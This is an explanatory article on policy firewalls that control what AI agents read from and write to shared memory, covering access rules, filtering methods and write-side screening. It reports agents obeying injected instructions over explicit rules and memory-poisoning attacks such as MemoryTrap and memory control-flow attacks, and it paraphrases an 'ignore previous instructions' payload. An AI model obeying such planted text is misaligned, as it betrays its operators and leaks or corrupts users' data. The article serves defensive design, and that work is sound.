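# Policy firewalls between AI agents and shared memory, and their limits

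## What is shared agent memory, and where does a policy firewall sit?

A policy firewall is software that sits between a group of AI agents and a memory database they all read from and write to. Whenever an agent tries to fetch or save a record, the firewall checks the request against rules about who is asking and what the record is. It allows the request, denies it, redacts part of the record, or quarantines the record until someone reviews it. The name comes from network firewalls, which filter traffic between computers by similar rules.

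The need for a policy firewall arises when agents with different duties share one memory store, and vendors already sell products that allow this. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a product in which several agents can use the same memory with different access rights. For example, they might only read a company-wide store but read and change the stores for individual users.

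### Agents and their memory

An AI agent is a large language model running inside a program loop. The program gives the model input, the model chooses an action such as a search or a message, and the program carries out the action and returns the result. The model keeps nothing between calls, so anything meant to influence its next action must be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore call such models stateless unless another mechanism supplies a memory, in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*.

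Persistent memory is that mechanism, a database outside the model whose contents outlast the session. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that has no memory and so retries on Monday the fix that crashed the software on Friday. It also cites a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, on which completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a model with only a long context window replaced an agent with active memory. Few operators would give up memory's benefits for secrecy, so the practical question is how to control it.

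Du writes the working of such an agent as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$. The read function $R$ fetches relevant records from the memory $M_t$, and the model $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$ based on the input, those records and the agent's current goals $g_t$. The function $U$ then updates the memory with what happened, including feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward signal $r_t$. In a well-designed system, $U$ appends new records and also summarises, deduplicates and deletes existing ones. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps afterwards. When several agents share $M$, the pollution can also spread between them, because one agent's $R$ can fetch what another agent's $U$ wrote.

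The usual way to implement $R$ is similarity search. A separate model turns every record into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings lie close together. It does the same to the query. The store then scores each record $m$ against the query $q$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $e(q)$ and $e(m)$:

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{e(q) \cdot e(m)}{\lVert e(q) \rVert\ \lVert e(m) \rVert}$$

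The $k$ records with the highest scores go into the agent's context window, where $k$ is small, often no more than 20. The score depends only on the wording of the query and the record, not on which agent sent the query, so a high score is no evidence that the agent is allowed to read the record.

### One store, three agents

Suppose a company runs a support agent that answers customers, a finance agent that handles invoices, and a planning agent that schedules deliveries. All three use one memory store. The finance agent saves a note that a customer disputes the March invoice and that the company has put the account on hold. Only finance may read this note.

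The customer now writes to ask why an order is late. The support agent searches the store for recent problems with the customer's account, and the billing note ranks near the top because it concerns the same customer and the likely cause of the delay. With ranking by similarity alone, the note goes straight into the support agent's context window, and the agent then writes its reply to the customer.

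In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) use much the same case to illustrate unauthorised leakage. They built MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, describes a version with groups of users instead of agents. In its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, one group's query retrieves another group's business information from a database they share. The category is still on the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

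Standards for who may read what in shared memory are underdeveloped. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, note that even frameworks that support shared memory under-specify basic matters, such as whether one agent may read another's long-term memory and whether the unit of access is a document, a chunk or a single entry. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, coded 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that the literature focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it.

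### Scope, and what a sound answer is

To apply a rule to the billing note, a firewall needs more than its text. Margalit and colleagues define a write as a tuple of five elements:

$$w_i = (a_i, c_i, s_i, t_i, p_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent that writes, $c_i$ is the content, $s_i$ is the scope, $t_i$ is the time of the write, and $p_i$ is the provenance, or recorded origin, of the memory. For the billing note, $a_i$ is the finance agent, $c_i$ is the sentence about the disputed invoice, $s_i$ is "finance", $t_i$ is when the note was saved, and $p_i$ might point to the billing system entry the agent took the fact from.

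A record's scope is the set of agents entitled to see it. The levels of scope nest, from a single agent, to a fleet (a team of agents with a common job), to a tenant (the customer organisation whose agents use the service). In the example, the company is the tenant, and support, finance and planning are three fleets with one agent each. Only the agents in a fleet may see a record with that fleet's scope. Ding and colleagues also use "scope" to cover the task, the tool and the period for which a record may be used. A deployed policy may well need those conditions too. For example, finance might open the note to support for the length of one complaint. But the nested levels are enough to state the central requirement.

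Let $\text{auth}(a_j, s_i, G)$ mean that agent $a_j$ has the right, under the governing policy $G$, to see a record of scope $s_i$. If $r_j$ is the set of records that agent $a_j$ receives in answer to a query, the answer is scope-sound when

$$w_i \in r_j \implies \text{auth}(a_j, s_i, G)$$

for every record $w_i$. In words: if a record is in the result, the requesting agent has a right to its scope. The support agent has no right to finance scope, so any answer to it that contains the billing note breaks the condition, however well the note fits the question.

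The condition must hold at every level of scope and on every route to the store. A program that checks only whether the agent and the record belong to the same tenant will give the support agent the billing note, since both belong to the company. Margalit and colleagues found this fault on one route into MemClaw, and its operators then fixed it. The condition covers only the records that an agent receives, so it is weaker than noninterference, which requires that forbidden records do not affect anything the agent can observe.

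The implication runs one way only, and an empty answer always satisfies it. A firewall that refused every request would be perfectly scope-sound and of no use to anyone. For this reason Margalit and colleagues count two kinds of error. A leak delivers a record that the firewall should have withheld. A miss withholds a record that it should have delivered, as when a second finance agent searches for the billing note and gets nothing. Each has its own rate:

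$$\text{leak rate} = \frac{\text{leaks}}{\text{attempts that the policy forbids}}$$

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{attempts that the policy permits}}$$

A firewall that refuses everything has a leak rate of 0 and a miss rate of 1, so a buyer can learn little from a leak rate published alone. A miss can occur because a rule is too strict or because the similarity search ranks the permitted record just below the $k$-th place. Unless a test separates the two causes, it may count poor retrieval as a firewall error.

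### The firewall in the data path

On a read, the firewall receives the agent's query and identity, the search runs, and only records that satisfy the policy reach the context window. In Margalit and colleagues' architecture, the search returns candidates, the policy filter removes forbidden ones, a further step resolves outdated versions, another attaches provenance, and the agent receives the ranked remainder. On a write, the firewall checks the proposed record before it reaches the store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes one such write-side filter, AM-Sentry, which puts each candidate memory into a fixed structure and tests it against rules before admitting it.

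The identity has to come from outside the model's own text. MemClaw's gateway, which receives requests, derives it from the access key the operator issued to the agent and removes any agent identity the caller supplied. A support agent therefore gains nothing by claiming in its query to be the finance agent.

Telling the support agent in its prompt not to use billing notes may look simpler, but the note still enters the context window, so secrecy depends on whether the model complies. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured such compliance for tools, the external functions that an agent can call. With forbidden tools visible in the context, three models selected them in 48–68% of adversarial scenarios despite explicit instructions not to. False claims of rank, such as a message from a supposed chief financial officer, raised the rate to as much as 96%. Listing exactly which tools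 the model might use reduced violations to 4–37%, depending on the model. When a filter outside the model removed the forbidden tools from view, the rate was 0% by construction.

Uppala is a single independent researcher who tested only three models, and he studied tools, not memories. His result of zero also depends on the filter working correctly. Still, the mechanism should apply fairly well to memory, because a model cannot repeat a record that never entered its context. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) notes that traditional access control uses explicit, deterministic rules, whereas how reliably a language model will follow such rules is an open empirical question. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers to enforce authorisation checks in a deterministic, auditable way rather than delegate them to the model.

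The other alternative is to give every fleet a physically separate store. This protects the billing note better than any filter, since the support agent has no connection to the database that holds it, but it makes coordination harder. Yu and colleagues observe that separate memories improve isolation but need explicit synchronisation, without which the agents' information becomes inconsistent. For example, the planning agent has good reason to learn that deliveries to the customer are on hold. With a shared store, the finance agent can save that one fact with company-wide scope, while with separate stores somebody must build and maintain a process that copies it across, and that process needs its own rules. Yu and colleagues report that most real systems lie between the extremes, with local working memory and some selectively shared material.

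### The reference monitor

The United States Air Force faced this choice half a century ago. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for a panel that the Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. It was paying for separate computers and for clearing every user of a system to the highest level of secrecy on it. The panel thought secure sharing might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent.

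Its central idea was the reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user behind that program may do. The permissions form a matrix, with those who request access in the rows and the things they request in the columns. For the three agents it might look like this:

| | Billing note (finance scope) | Delivery calendar (company scope) | Draft reply (support agent's own scope) |
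|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | no access | read | read, write |
| Finance agent | read, write | read | no access |
| Planning agent | no access | read, write | no access |

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that enforces such a matrix:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone able to alter it can grant themselves access. An agent that can edit the firewall's rules, or change the scope of the billing note, defeats the firewall without ever breaking a rule.
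- It must always be invoked. If some programs bypass the check, Anderson reasoned, those programs become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny as the mechanism itself.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

He applied the list to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor because, with its supporting software, it contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The size requirement is also a problem for agent memory, because exhaustive testing can cover a few comparisons of agent, scope and policy but not a language model that judges whether a request seems appropriate.

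Anderson also stated that the concept presupposes positive identification of all users at all times. An access key can establish that a request comes from the support agent, but not whose words led the agent to make it.

### Whom the firewall faces

Much of the time, a firewall deals with an agent that works as its developers intended but requests more than it should. The support agent is an example, because its broad similarity search matches notes outside its scope. Anderson remarked that the controls in the commercial systems of his day existed to contain such accidents and errors. A correct scope check on every route handles them well, and an agent that does not get the billing note answers from the remaining results.

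Text can also mislead an agent. A customer's email might contain instructions telling the support agent to collect everything on file about an account. The agent's request carries its genuine identity, so the firewall can't distinguish it from a legitimate one. The scope check still withholds the billing note, but it doesn't protect the records that the support agent is allowed to read. The agent can also write to shared memory, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how a compromised agent writes hostile entries that other agents then consult.

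An outsider with no access key can also attack the store without contacting it, by sending an email that an agent saves as a memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* attributes this vulnerability to current memory systems that store inputs without restriction. Ding and colleagues add that such a record can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, when nothing in the current prompt looks wrong. Scope soundness gives no protection in this case. If the support agent saves the email with company-wide scope, the finance and planning agents are allowed to read it, so an answer that contains it is neither a leak nor a miss. To stop the attack, the firewall has to act when the memory is written, based on where the text came from.

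## How does the firewall decide what an agent may read?

Take again the support agent's search for recent problems with the customer's account, for which the finance agent's billing note is a close match. A typical firewall handles the request in eight steps:

1. The support agent's program sends the query with a credential, such as an access key or a signed token. The firewall checks the credential and derives the identity "support agent" from it.
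2. It looks up the rules for that identity. Here they permit records with support scope or company scope.
3. The similarity search generates candidates.
4. A filter removes every candidate that the rules forbid, including the billing note. Some systems filter before or during the search instead.
5. Where the policy permits only part of a record, the firewall redacts or rewrites the rest. Support might receive a delivery record without the driver's phone number.
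6. A finer ranking orders the remaining records, for example by relevance and age.
7. The top $k$ records enter the agent's context window.
8. The firewall logs who asked, what it delivered and what it refused.

The order of filtering and scoring matters for secrecy as well as speed. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory framework from Microsoft in which a language model scores how relevant each candidate record is to the query. Scoring runs after the filter, so the model never receives a record that the filter has removed. If scoring ran first, forbidden text would enter the model's prompt before the filter acted.

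### Identity from outside the model

The first step fails if the agent can fill in its own identity or choose where to search. The documentation for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory, a memory service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes both the problem and a remedy. The service sorts long-term memories into namespaces, which look like folder paths. Finance records might sit under `/finance/` and company-wide ones under `/shared/`. According to AWS's *RetrieveMemoryRecords*, the caller supplies the query, the number of results wanted and the namespace in each search request.

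If a developer lets the language model write the namespace, and nothing else checks it, the support agent can search the finance records by writing `/finance/`. It might do so by mistake or because it followed an instruction in a customer's email.

The risk also exists when ordinary code writes the namespace. Often one backend program calls the memory service on behalf of many users. The service can identify only the backend's role and cannot verify which user a request is for, as AWS's *Access AgentCore Memory through a gateway* explains. The application must set the correct user identifier and namespace on every request, so a bug can give one customer another's records.

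The remedy arrived in August 2026, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announced identity checks at a gateway in front of the memory service. The caller presents a signed token from a login provider. The token contains claims, such as `sub`, which identifies the user or agent to whom the provider issued it. The gateway validates the token and then makes its claims available to the access rules, as AWS describes. Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. The central rule for isolating users is one comparison:

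`context.input.actorId == principal.getTag("sub")`

The left side is the user or agent whose memories are being requested, and the right side is the identity in the token. The model can write any `actorId`, but no permission applies if the two sides differ.

AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* states how the gateway combines several rules. If $P$ is the set of rules that permit and $F$ the set of rules that forbid, a request $q$ passes when

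$$\big(\exists\, p \in P : p \text{ matches } q\big)\ \wedge\ \neg\big(\exists\, f \in F : f \text{ matches } q\big)$$

The gateway allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. It therefore refuses any request that no rule covers, so an administrator who forgets a rule tends to block a legitimate read rather than expose data. The gateway may also refuse a request because a rule refers to a field the request lacks. This mistake is easy to make because nothing warns the developer when the rule is created. AWS advises running new rules in a log-only mode first.

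When users log in with tokens, the gateway forwards every permitted request under its own role. The memory service no longer receives the original caller's identity, so any older rule that denied a particular caller access stops working. The operator has to rewrite that rule in Cedar.

### Namespaces bound to cloud permissions

When each agent has its own role in the cloud account, an operator can attach the list of permitted namespaces to that role. AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* gives an example of a permission that lets its holder retrieve memories from `summaries/agent1/` and the paths below it. In the example company, the support role would get `/support/` and `/shared/`, while the finance role would get `/finance/` and `/shared/`. If the support agent requests memories from `/finance/`, the cloud's permission system denies the request.

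AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends this arrangement because it also catches a namespace that the agent has built incorrectly. It accepts shared namespaces, such as a product knowledge base for all support agents, provided that somebody designed them and granted access explicitly. It also recommends an alarm on attempts to read across namespaces. The alarm is useful even when the request fails, because a support agent that suddenly asks for finance records may be following somebody else's instructions.

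Because a namespace is a string of characters, a rule for everything that begins with `/actors/Alice` also covers `/actors/Alice2`, which may belong to a different customer. AWS therefore tells developers to end each namespace with a slash. Developers can build namespaces from templates with placeholders for the user, the session and the method of extracting memories. Since August 2026, they can also define up to five placeholders of their own, such as tenant or team, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* (2026).

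This kind of rule applies to the request and doesn't check individual records. It requires only a few string comparisons before any search begins, so an auditor can examine it completely. But it protects the billing note only if the note is saved in the right namespace. If the finance agent saves it under `/shared/`, the support agent is allowed to search `/shared/` and can retrieve it. Namespaces also work better for records with one obvious audience than for those with several. A note meant for finance and planning but not support needs its own namespace or a second copy.

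### Permissions computed from a record's origin

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, developed at Accenture, that computes who may read a record from how the record was created, instead of sorting records into compartments. The framework distinguishes users, agents and resources, where a resource is a tool or data source such as the billing system. Two graphs hold the permissions at any given time. One links each user to the agents the user may invoke, and the other links each agent to the resources it may access. An administrator grants a permission by adding a link and revokes it by deleting the link.

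Every memory fragment $m$ carries a permanent record of the agents that contributed to it, $\mathcal{A}(m)$, and the resources they accessed in creating it, $\mathcal{R}(m)$. Let $\mathcal{A}(u,t)$ be the agents that user $u$ may invoke at time $t$, and $\mathcal{R}(a,t)$ the resources that agent $a$ may access. When agent $a$ works for user $u$, the condition for reading $m$ has two parts. First, the user must have permission to invoke every agent that helped create the fragment:

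$$\mathcal{A}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(u,t)$$

Second, the agent now reading must have permission to access every resource behind it:

$$\mathcal{R}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(a,t)$$

A fragment that draws on more agents and resources can only have fewer readers.

Suppose the company used to let its support agent query the billing system, and then revoked that permission. The finance agent had written the billing note from the billing system, so $\mathcal{A}(m)$ = {finance agent} and $\mathcal{R}(m)$ = {billing system}. An account manager who may invoke both agents asks the support agent about the customer:

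| | Before the revocation | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents the manager may invoke | support, finance | support, finance |
| Resources the support agent may access | ticket system, billing system | ticket system |
| Is $\mathcal{A}(m)$ a subset of the manager's agents? | yes | yes |
| Is $\mathcal{R}(m)$ a subset of the support agent's resources? | yes | no |
| May the support agent read the note for the manager? | yes | no |

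The note has not changed, but the system tests the condition on every read, so deleting one link blocks access to all the old fragments that depended on it. The manager can still reach the note through the finance agent, which keeps its access to the billing system. With namespaces, the company would have to find and move any billing information that had accumulated in places the support agent can read.

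The condition is only as reliable as the record of origin. If a clerk tells the finance agent about the disputed invoice in a chat, and the agent saves this without querying the billing system, $\mathcal{R}(m)$ is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so every agent passes the resource test, and the support agent could read the note for the manager even after the revocation.

The condition also leaves out which user contributed a fragment, although the system stores this. Alone, the condition would let one user see another's private fragments if both may invoke the same agents. The implementation deals with this by keeping private and shared fragments apart. For each query, it searches the user's own fragments and the shared ones separately, and applies the condition to the shared ones.

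Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three experiments, which mainly measured whether sharing saves work:

- Five users put questions about 609 news articles to six specialist agents. Accuracy stayed above 0.90 on average with shared memory. Compared with isolated memories, calls to resources fell by up to 61% when half of the questions overlapped between users, and by 59% when three quarters did. All five users could invoke all six agents, so this experiment did not test restrictions between users.
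- Four users with different roles worked on 200 business queries that GPT-4o had written. Only the strategy director could consult all four agents. Partial sharing reduced the number of resource calls. The queries had no reference answers, so nobody could score accuracy.
- Five users asked 100 scientific questions repeatedly while the experimenters first added permissions, up to 25 links, and then removed them. Accuracy rose and fell with access. The usage counts showed users reaching only the agents and resources that the graph granted.

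None of the experiments included an attacker. The last one gives some evidence that the code follows changing permissions under ordinary use, but not that it withstands a user or agent trying to get round them. The counts cover calls to agents and resources, not whether each delivered fragment contained forbidden content. Rezazadeh and colleagues concede that policy breaches can still occur because the framework relies on language models.

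They also describe read policies in which a language model redacts or paraphrases a fragment before delivery. But in all the experiments, the system returned permitted fragments word for word, so the results don't show how well redaction on reading works.

### Labels inferred by a language model

Namespaces and permission graphs both require people to maintain them. AIM shifts that work to a language model. When a user's message contains something worth remembering, the model extracts it and labels it private or public. A user $u$ may then see a memory $m$ when

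$$\text{label}(m) = \text{public}\quad \text{or}\quad \text{owner}(m) = u$$

Every user of the system can read a memory labelled public. The model only chooses the label, and the database enforces the access rule with a fixed filter. Johnson and colleagues therefore describe memories labelled private as structurally inaccessible to other users. That describes the filter fairly, but the filter doesn't protect a private fact mislabelled as public.

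To test the labelling, they built a benchmark of 672 interactions among 93 simulated users in coding, customer support, education and travel planning. GPT-4o generated the interactions and human researchers checked each one. Averaged over the four domains, GPT-5.4 chose the expected label 96.0% of the time, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 both 95.0%, Mistral-Large-3 90.8% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 89.5%. About 73% of the memories are private, so a program that labelled everything private would have scored fairly well.

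If the model labels a private memory public, the filter works correctly but still delivers it to anyone whose query matches it closely enough, whereas the opposite error only keeps something useful from other users. The published accuracy combines both kinds of error, so a reader cannot tell how many of GPT-5.4's errors, which total 4%, would expose a private memory. The benchmark also contains 60 adversarial queries, in which one user tries to reach another's information, but Johnson and colleagues report no separate leak rate for them.

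Some of the errors come from messages that have no clearly correct label. In one benchmark example, a customer says that their package seems delayed and asks whether the weather is to blame. This is hard to label because the message is about one customer's package, but a storm could affect other customers too.

Two labels are also too few for the billing note. Marking it private hides it from a second finance employee, while marking it public shows it to the support agent. Johnson and colleagues suggest, as future work, limiting public memories to subsets of users. The model would then have to choose among many audiences, which is presumably harder than choosing between two labels. A cautious operator could let the model suggest a label but use fixed rules to limit how wide the audience can be. For example, a rule could keep anything the finance agent writes within finance, whatever label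 the model suggests.

### Rules that match tool names

Some commercial products put the rule on the tool an agent calls, without looking at the record at all. Waxell's *Cross-Agent Isolation Policy* documents the format. An administrator lists patterns for the names of tools that read another agent's data, such as `memory.read_other_*`, where the asterisk stands for any characters. When an agent is about to call a matching tool, the software looks in the call's arguments for the agent whose data it would read. It then compares the pair with an allowlist, which might contain an entry like this:

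`{"source": "finance-bot", "target": "audit-logger"}`

An entry can also name a trust group, in which case it applies only if both agents belong to that group. If no entry permits the read, the software blocks it, issues a warning or strips the data from the response, depending on the setting.

Such a rule is quick to write and needs no change to the database, but it depends on how tools are named. The pattern above matches `memory.read_other_agent` but not `memory.readOther`, so a developer who renames a tool can disable the check by accident. The software also needs to find the target in the arguments. If it isn't there, the software reports the target as unknown, and Waxell describes a violation only for a target that is present and not on the allowlist.

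A more basic problem is that a rule covering a whole shared store can't separate the records inside it. The example policy in Waxell's documentation allows every agent to read a target called `shared-memory`. If that store holds all the company's records, the rule lets the support agent read both the billing note and the delivery calendar. Such rules are suited to keeping agents out of each other's private working memory, but within a shared store something else has to check the individual records.

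### Filtering before or after the search

The firewall can check individual records before or after the similarity search. Pre-filtering searches only the permitted records. Post-filtering searches the whole store and then removes forbidden records from the results.

Suppose $k$ is 10 and the customer has a long-running billing dispute, so 7 of the 10 records nearest to the support agent's query are finance notes. Post-filtering removes those 7 and returns 3. The store may hold dozens of other permitted records about the customer, but they rank 11th or lower, so the search doesn't retrieve them. Pre-filtering excludes all finance notes first and returns the 10 nearest remaining records, which are the same 3 and the next 7 permitted records.

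Both answers contain only records the agent is allowed to read. But post-filtering has caused up to 7 misses, and the agent might infer from the short list that hidden records exist.

The usual repair for post-filtering is to fetch more candidates than the agent needs. *SIEVE* (2025), a paper on filtered search, gives the rule. If $s$ is the share of records that the filter lets through, the system fetches

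$$\frac{k}{s}$$

candidates. With 30% permitted, 10 results require about 34 candidates. But the rule assumes that permitted records are spread evenly among the nearest ones, which is often false for agent memory. In the example, the support agent might be allowed to read 90% of the company's records. The rule would then suggest fetching 12 candidates. The first 10 contain only 3 permitted records, so 12 can contain at most 5. The finance notes are crowded near this particular query because they concern the same customer. A safer program keeps fetching until it has 10 permitted records or reaches a limit.

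### What pre-filtering costs

Pre-filtering is generally the best choice for complete results, but it is hard to make fast because large stores do not compare a query with every record. They search an approximate index, most often HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph that links each record to others with similar embeddings. The search starts at one record, moves to neighbours closer to the query, and stops when it finds none closer. It visits a small part of the store and occasionally misses a true nearest neighbour. Its recall is the share of true nearest neighbours that it finds.

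Filters interfere with this walk. If the search avoids forbidden records, it loses the links that run through them and may never reach permitted records that are connected only by those links. *Curator* (2026) describes how the graph's connectivity breaks down when few records pass the filter. If the search walks through forbidden records but leaves them out of the results, it keeps nearly all its recall, but its running time grows in proportion to $1/s$, according to *SIEVE*, so an agent that may read 1% of the store waits far longer than one that may read half of it.

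The simplest form of pre-filtering ignores the graph and computes the distance to every permitted record. This gives exact results, and it becomes cheaper as the permitted share falls. For a store of one million records and $k = 10$, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Permitted share | Candidates for post-filtering ($k/s$) | Distances for exact pre-filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 900,000 |
| 30% | 34 | 300,000 |
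| 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The columns count different operations, so the better method does not necessarily change at the point where the numbers cross, but measurements show the same trend. *RACORN* (2026) compared methods on five data sets with between 3% and 0.1% of records permitted. At 0.1%, exact pre-filtering was the fastest on all five. At a recall of 0.9, it was 6 to 238 times faster than RACORN-1, the graph method the paper proposes. RACORN-1 was 1.2 to 10 times faster than ordinary HNSW at every share tested. Two earlier graph methods, ACORN-1 and NaviX, lost recall as the permitted share fell.

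The test gave the pre-filter its list of permitted records in advance. A real firewall must derive the list from its policy, and *NaviX* (2025) found that such preparation takes more work as more records qualify. For a namespace, a simple lookup may produce the list. Collaborative Memory's condition requires two subset tests per fragment, and any change to the permission graphs can make a stored list out of date.

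When most records are permitted, the advantage shifts to post-filtering. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) found that post-filtering in pgvector, an extension for the PostgreSQL database, ran about as fast as pre-filtering in the search library FAISS, or slightly faster. *An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System* (Lu et al., 2026), which tested cases where 1% to 90% of records were permitted, gives part of the reason. Methods that check permission before computing a distance save work by skipping forbidden records, and there are few to skip when nearly every record is permitted.

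An operator can avoid the filter by building a separate index for each role. *Curator* reports that separate indexes give the fastest searches but use excessive memory. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that a record that $m$ roles may read has to be stored $m$ times. The company-wide delivery calendar, for example, would appear in the support, finance and planning indexes. A single common index keeps storage small, but much of the search effort goes to records that the role may not read.

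These results suggest that the choice of method should depend on how much of the memory an agent may read. In a service with a thousand tenants of similar size, each tenant owns about 0.1% of the records, so exact pre-filtering by tenant should be safe and fast. Inside one company, where the support agent may read most of what the search finds, filtering during the search or post-filtering with repeated fetching may take less computation. Post-filtering loads forbidden records into the firewall's working memory, so the firewall has to remove them before any model, cache or log receives the list.

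## How does the firewall decide what an agent may write?

A read filter can't help when a permitted record is false or carries an attacker's instructions, so the firewall also has to check what agents save. It must decide whether the agent may write to the requested location and whether the content is safe to store. The first check takes a few comparisons, as with reads, but the second is much harder because a program would have to judge what a text means and sometimes whether it is true.

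Suppose a customer's email falsely claims that the company's finance team has agreed to 90-day payment terms. The support agent saves the claim as a fact about the customer, with company-wide scope. Later, the finance agent looks up the customer before chasing an overdue invoice, finds the claim, and sends no reminder.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of poisoning, describes how an attacker who controls one tool result, such as the text of one email, gets that text into the session record. When the session ends, the ordinary write step can save the text to memory, where later sessions can retrieve it. The attacker doesn't need to alter the memory software, the prompts or any later tool result.

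When the finance agent reads the claim, it appears as company knowledge rather than a customer's email. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, makes this point in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, arguing that an agent that reads another's memory also takes on any malicious input the other agent picked up. His example is MemoryTrap, a method Cisco disclosed for compromising the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attacker's content reached persistent memory and other instructions that the agent trusted. One poisoned memory could then spread to other sessions and users, and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent delegates work to. Habler says the flaw has been fixed.

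OWASP lists the general problem as ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, in its top ten risks for agent applications. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry describes the core issue as an agent carrying untrusted input forward instead of only processing it.

### Permission to write

The firewall can let an agent read parts of the memory that it can't write to. In the example company, all three agents can read the delivery calendar, but only the planning agent can change it. The same approach would have kept the false payment terms from reaching the finance agent if the support agent had been allowed to write to `/support/` but not to `/shared/` or `/finance/`.

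Useful information that support finds also stays in `/support/`, even when planning needs it, such as a customer's new delivery address. A company can reduce this problem with promotion, in which an agent saves a record in its own scope and a separate check determines whether the record may move to a wider one.

Controlling where an agent may write helps less when one model reads from several places. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *From Storage to Steering* (2026), a study of what they call memory control flow attacks. In these attacks, a stored instruction, such as one to always use a certain tool, later changes which tools an agent calls or in what order. The attacker has no direct access to the memory store and only converses with the agent.

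The researchers took 36 tools from each of two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and paired a safe version of each tool with a risky one. After planting the instruction, they started a fresh session and gave the agent an ordinary task. With the malicious memory, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool in 97.2–100% of trials. The models never chose it with harmless memories or no memories.

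As a defence, the researchers stored the developers' rules and the users' preferences in separate indexes. A stronger version also told the model in its prompt that rules outrank preferences. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent still chose the risky tool:

| Framework and model | One index | Separate indexes | Separate indexes and priority instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
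| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Separate storage made a large difference in only one of the six cases. Most of the improvement came from the priority instruction, so it depended on the model following that instruction. Uppala measured the same weakness for tools. Xu and colleagues found that when the defence failed, the agent often had both the rule and the conflicting preference in its context and followed the preference. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow instructions more reliably, but the defence would still depend on their doing so. It is safer to keep the malicious instruction out of the store, which requires checking content before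 it is stored.

### OWASP Agent Memory Guard

The OWASP Agent Memory Guard is an open-source program that screens content in this way. It is OWASP's reference implementation of a defence against memory poisoning. It sits between an agent and its memory, which it treats as a set of named keys with values, such as `session.notes`. Several detectors examine each read and write:

- An integrity check protects keys that should never change, such as `identity.user_id`. The guard computes a SHA-256 hash of the original value, a short fingerprint that differs if even one character changes. A mismatch later reveals that somebody altered the value, even if they did so directly in the database without going through the guard.
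- A key check flags attempts to modify protected keys, such as everything under `system.`, whatever the new text is.
- Pattern detectors search the text for typical phrases of prompt injection (instructions hidden in data), for passwords and access tokens, and for personal data.
- A size check flags unusually large values, and another check flags keys that change unusually often.

A policy file then maps each kind of finding to an action. In the sample policy that OWASP publishes with version 0.2.2, the guard blocks prompt injection and changes to protected keys, redacts sensitive data, and quarantines oversized values. In OWASP's three example writes, the guard allows a note about discussing plans for the third quarter, redacts an access token in a note on credentials, and blocks a text that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send out emails.

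The guard logs every decision. It can also save snapshots of the memory, so an operator who discovers an attack can restore an earlier state. Restoring a snapshot also undoes the legitimate writes made since it was saved, which is a serious drawback if the poisoned entries went unnoticed for weeks.

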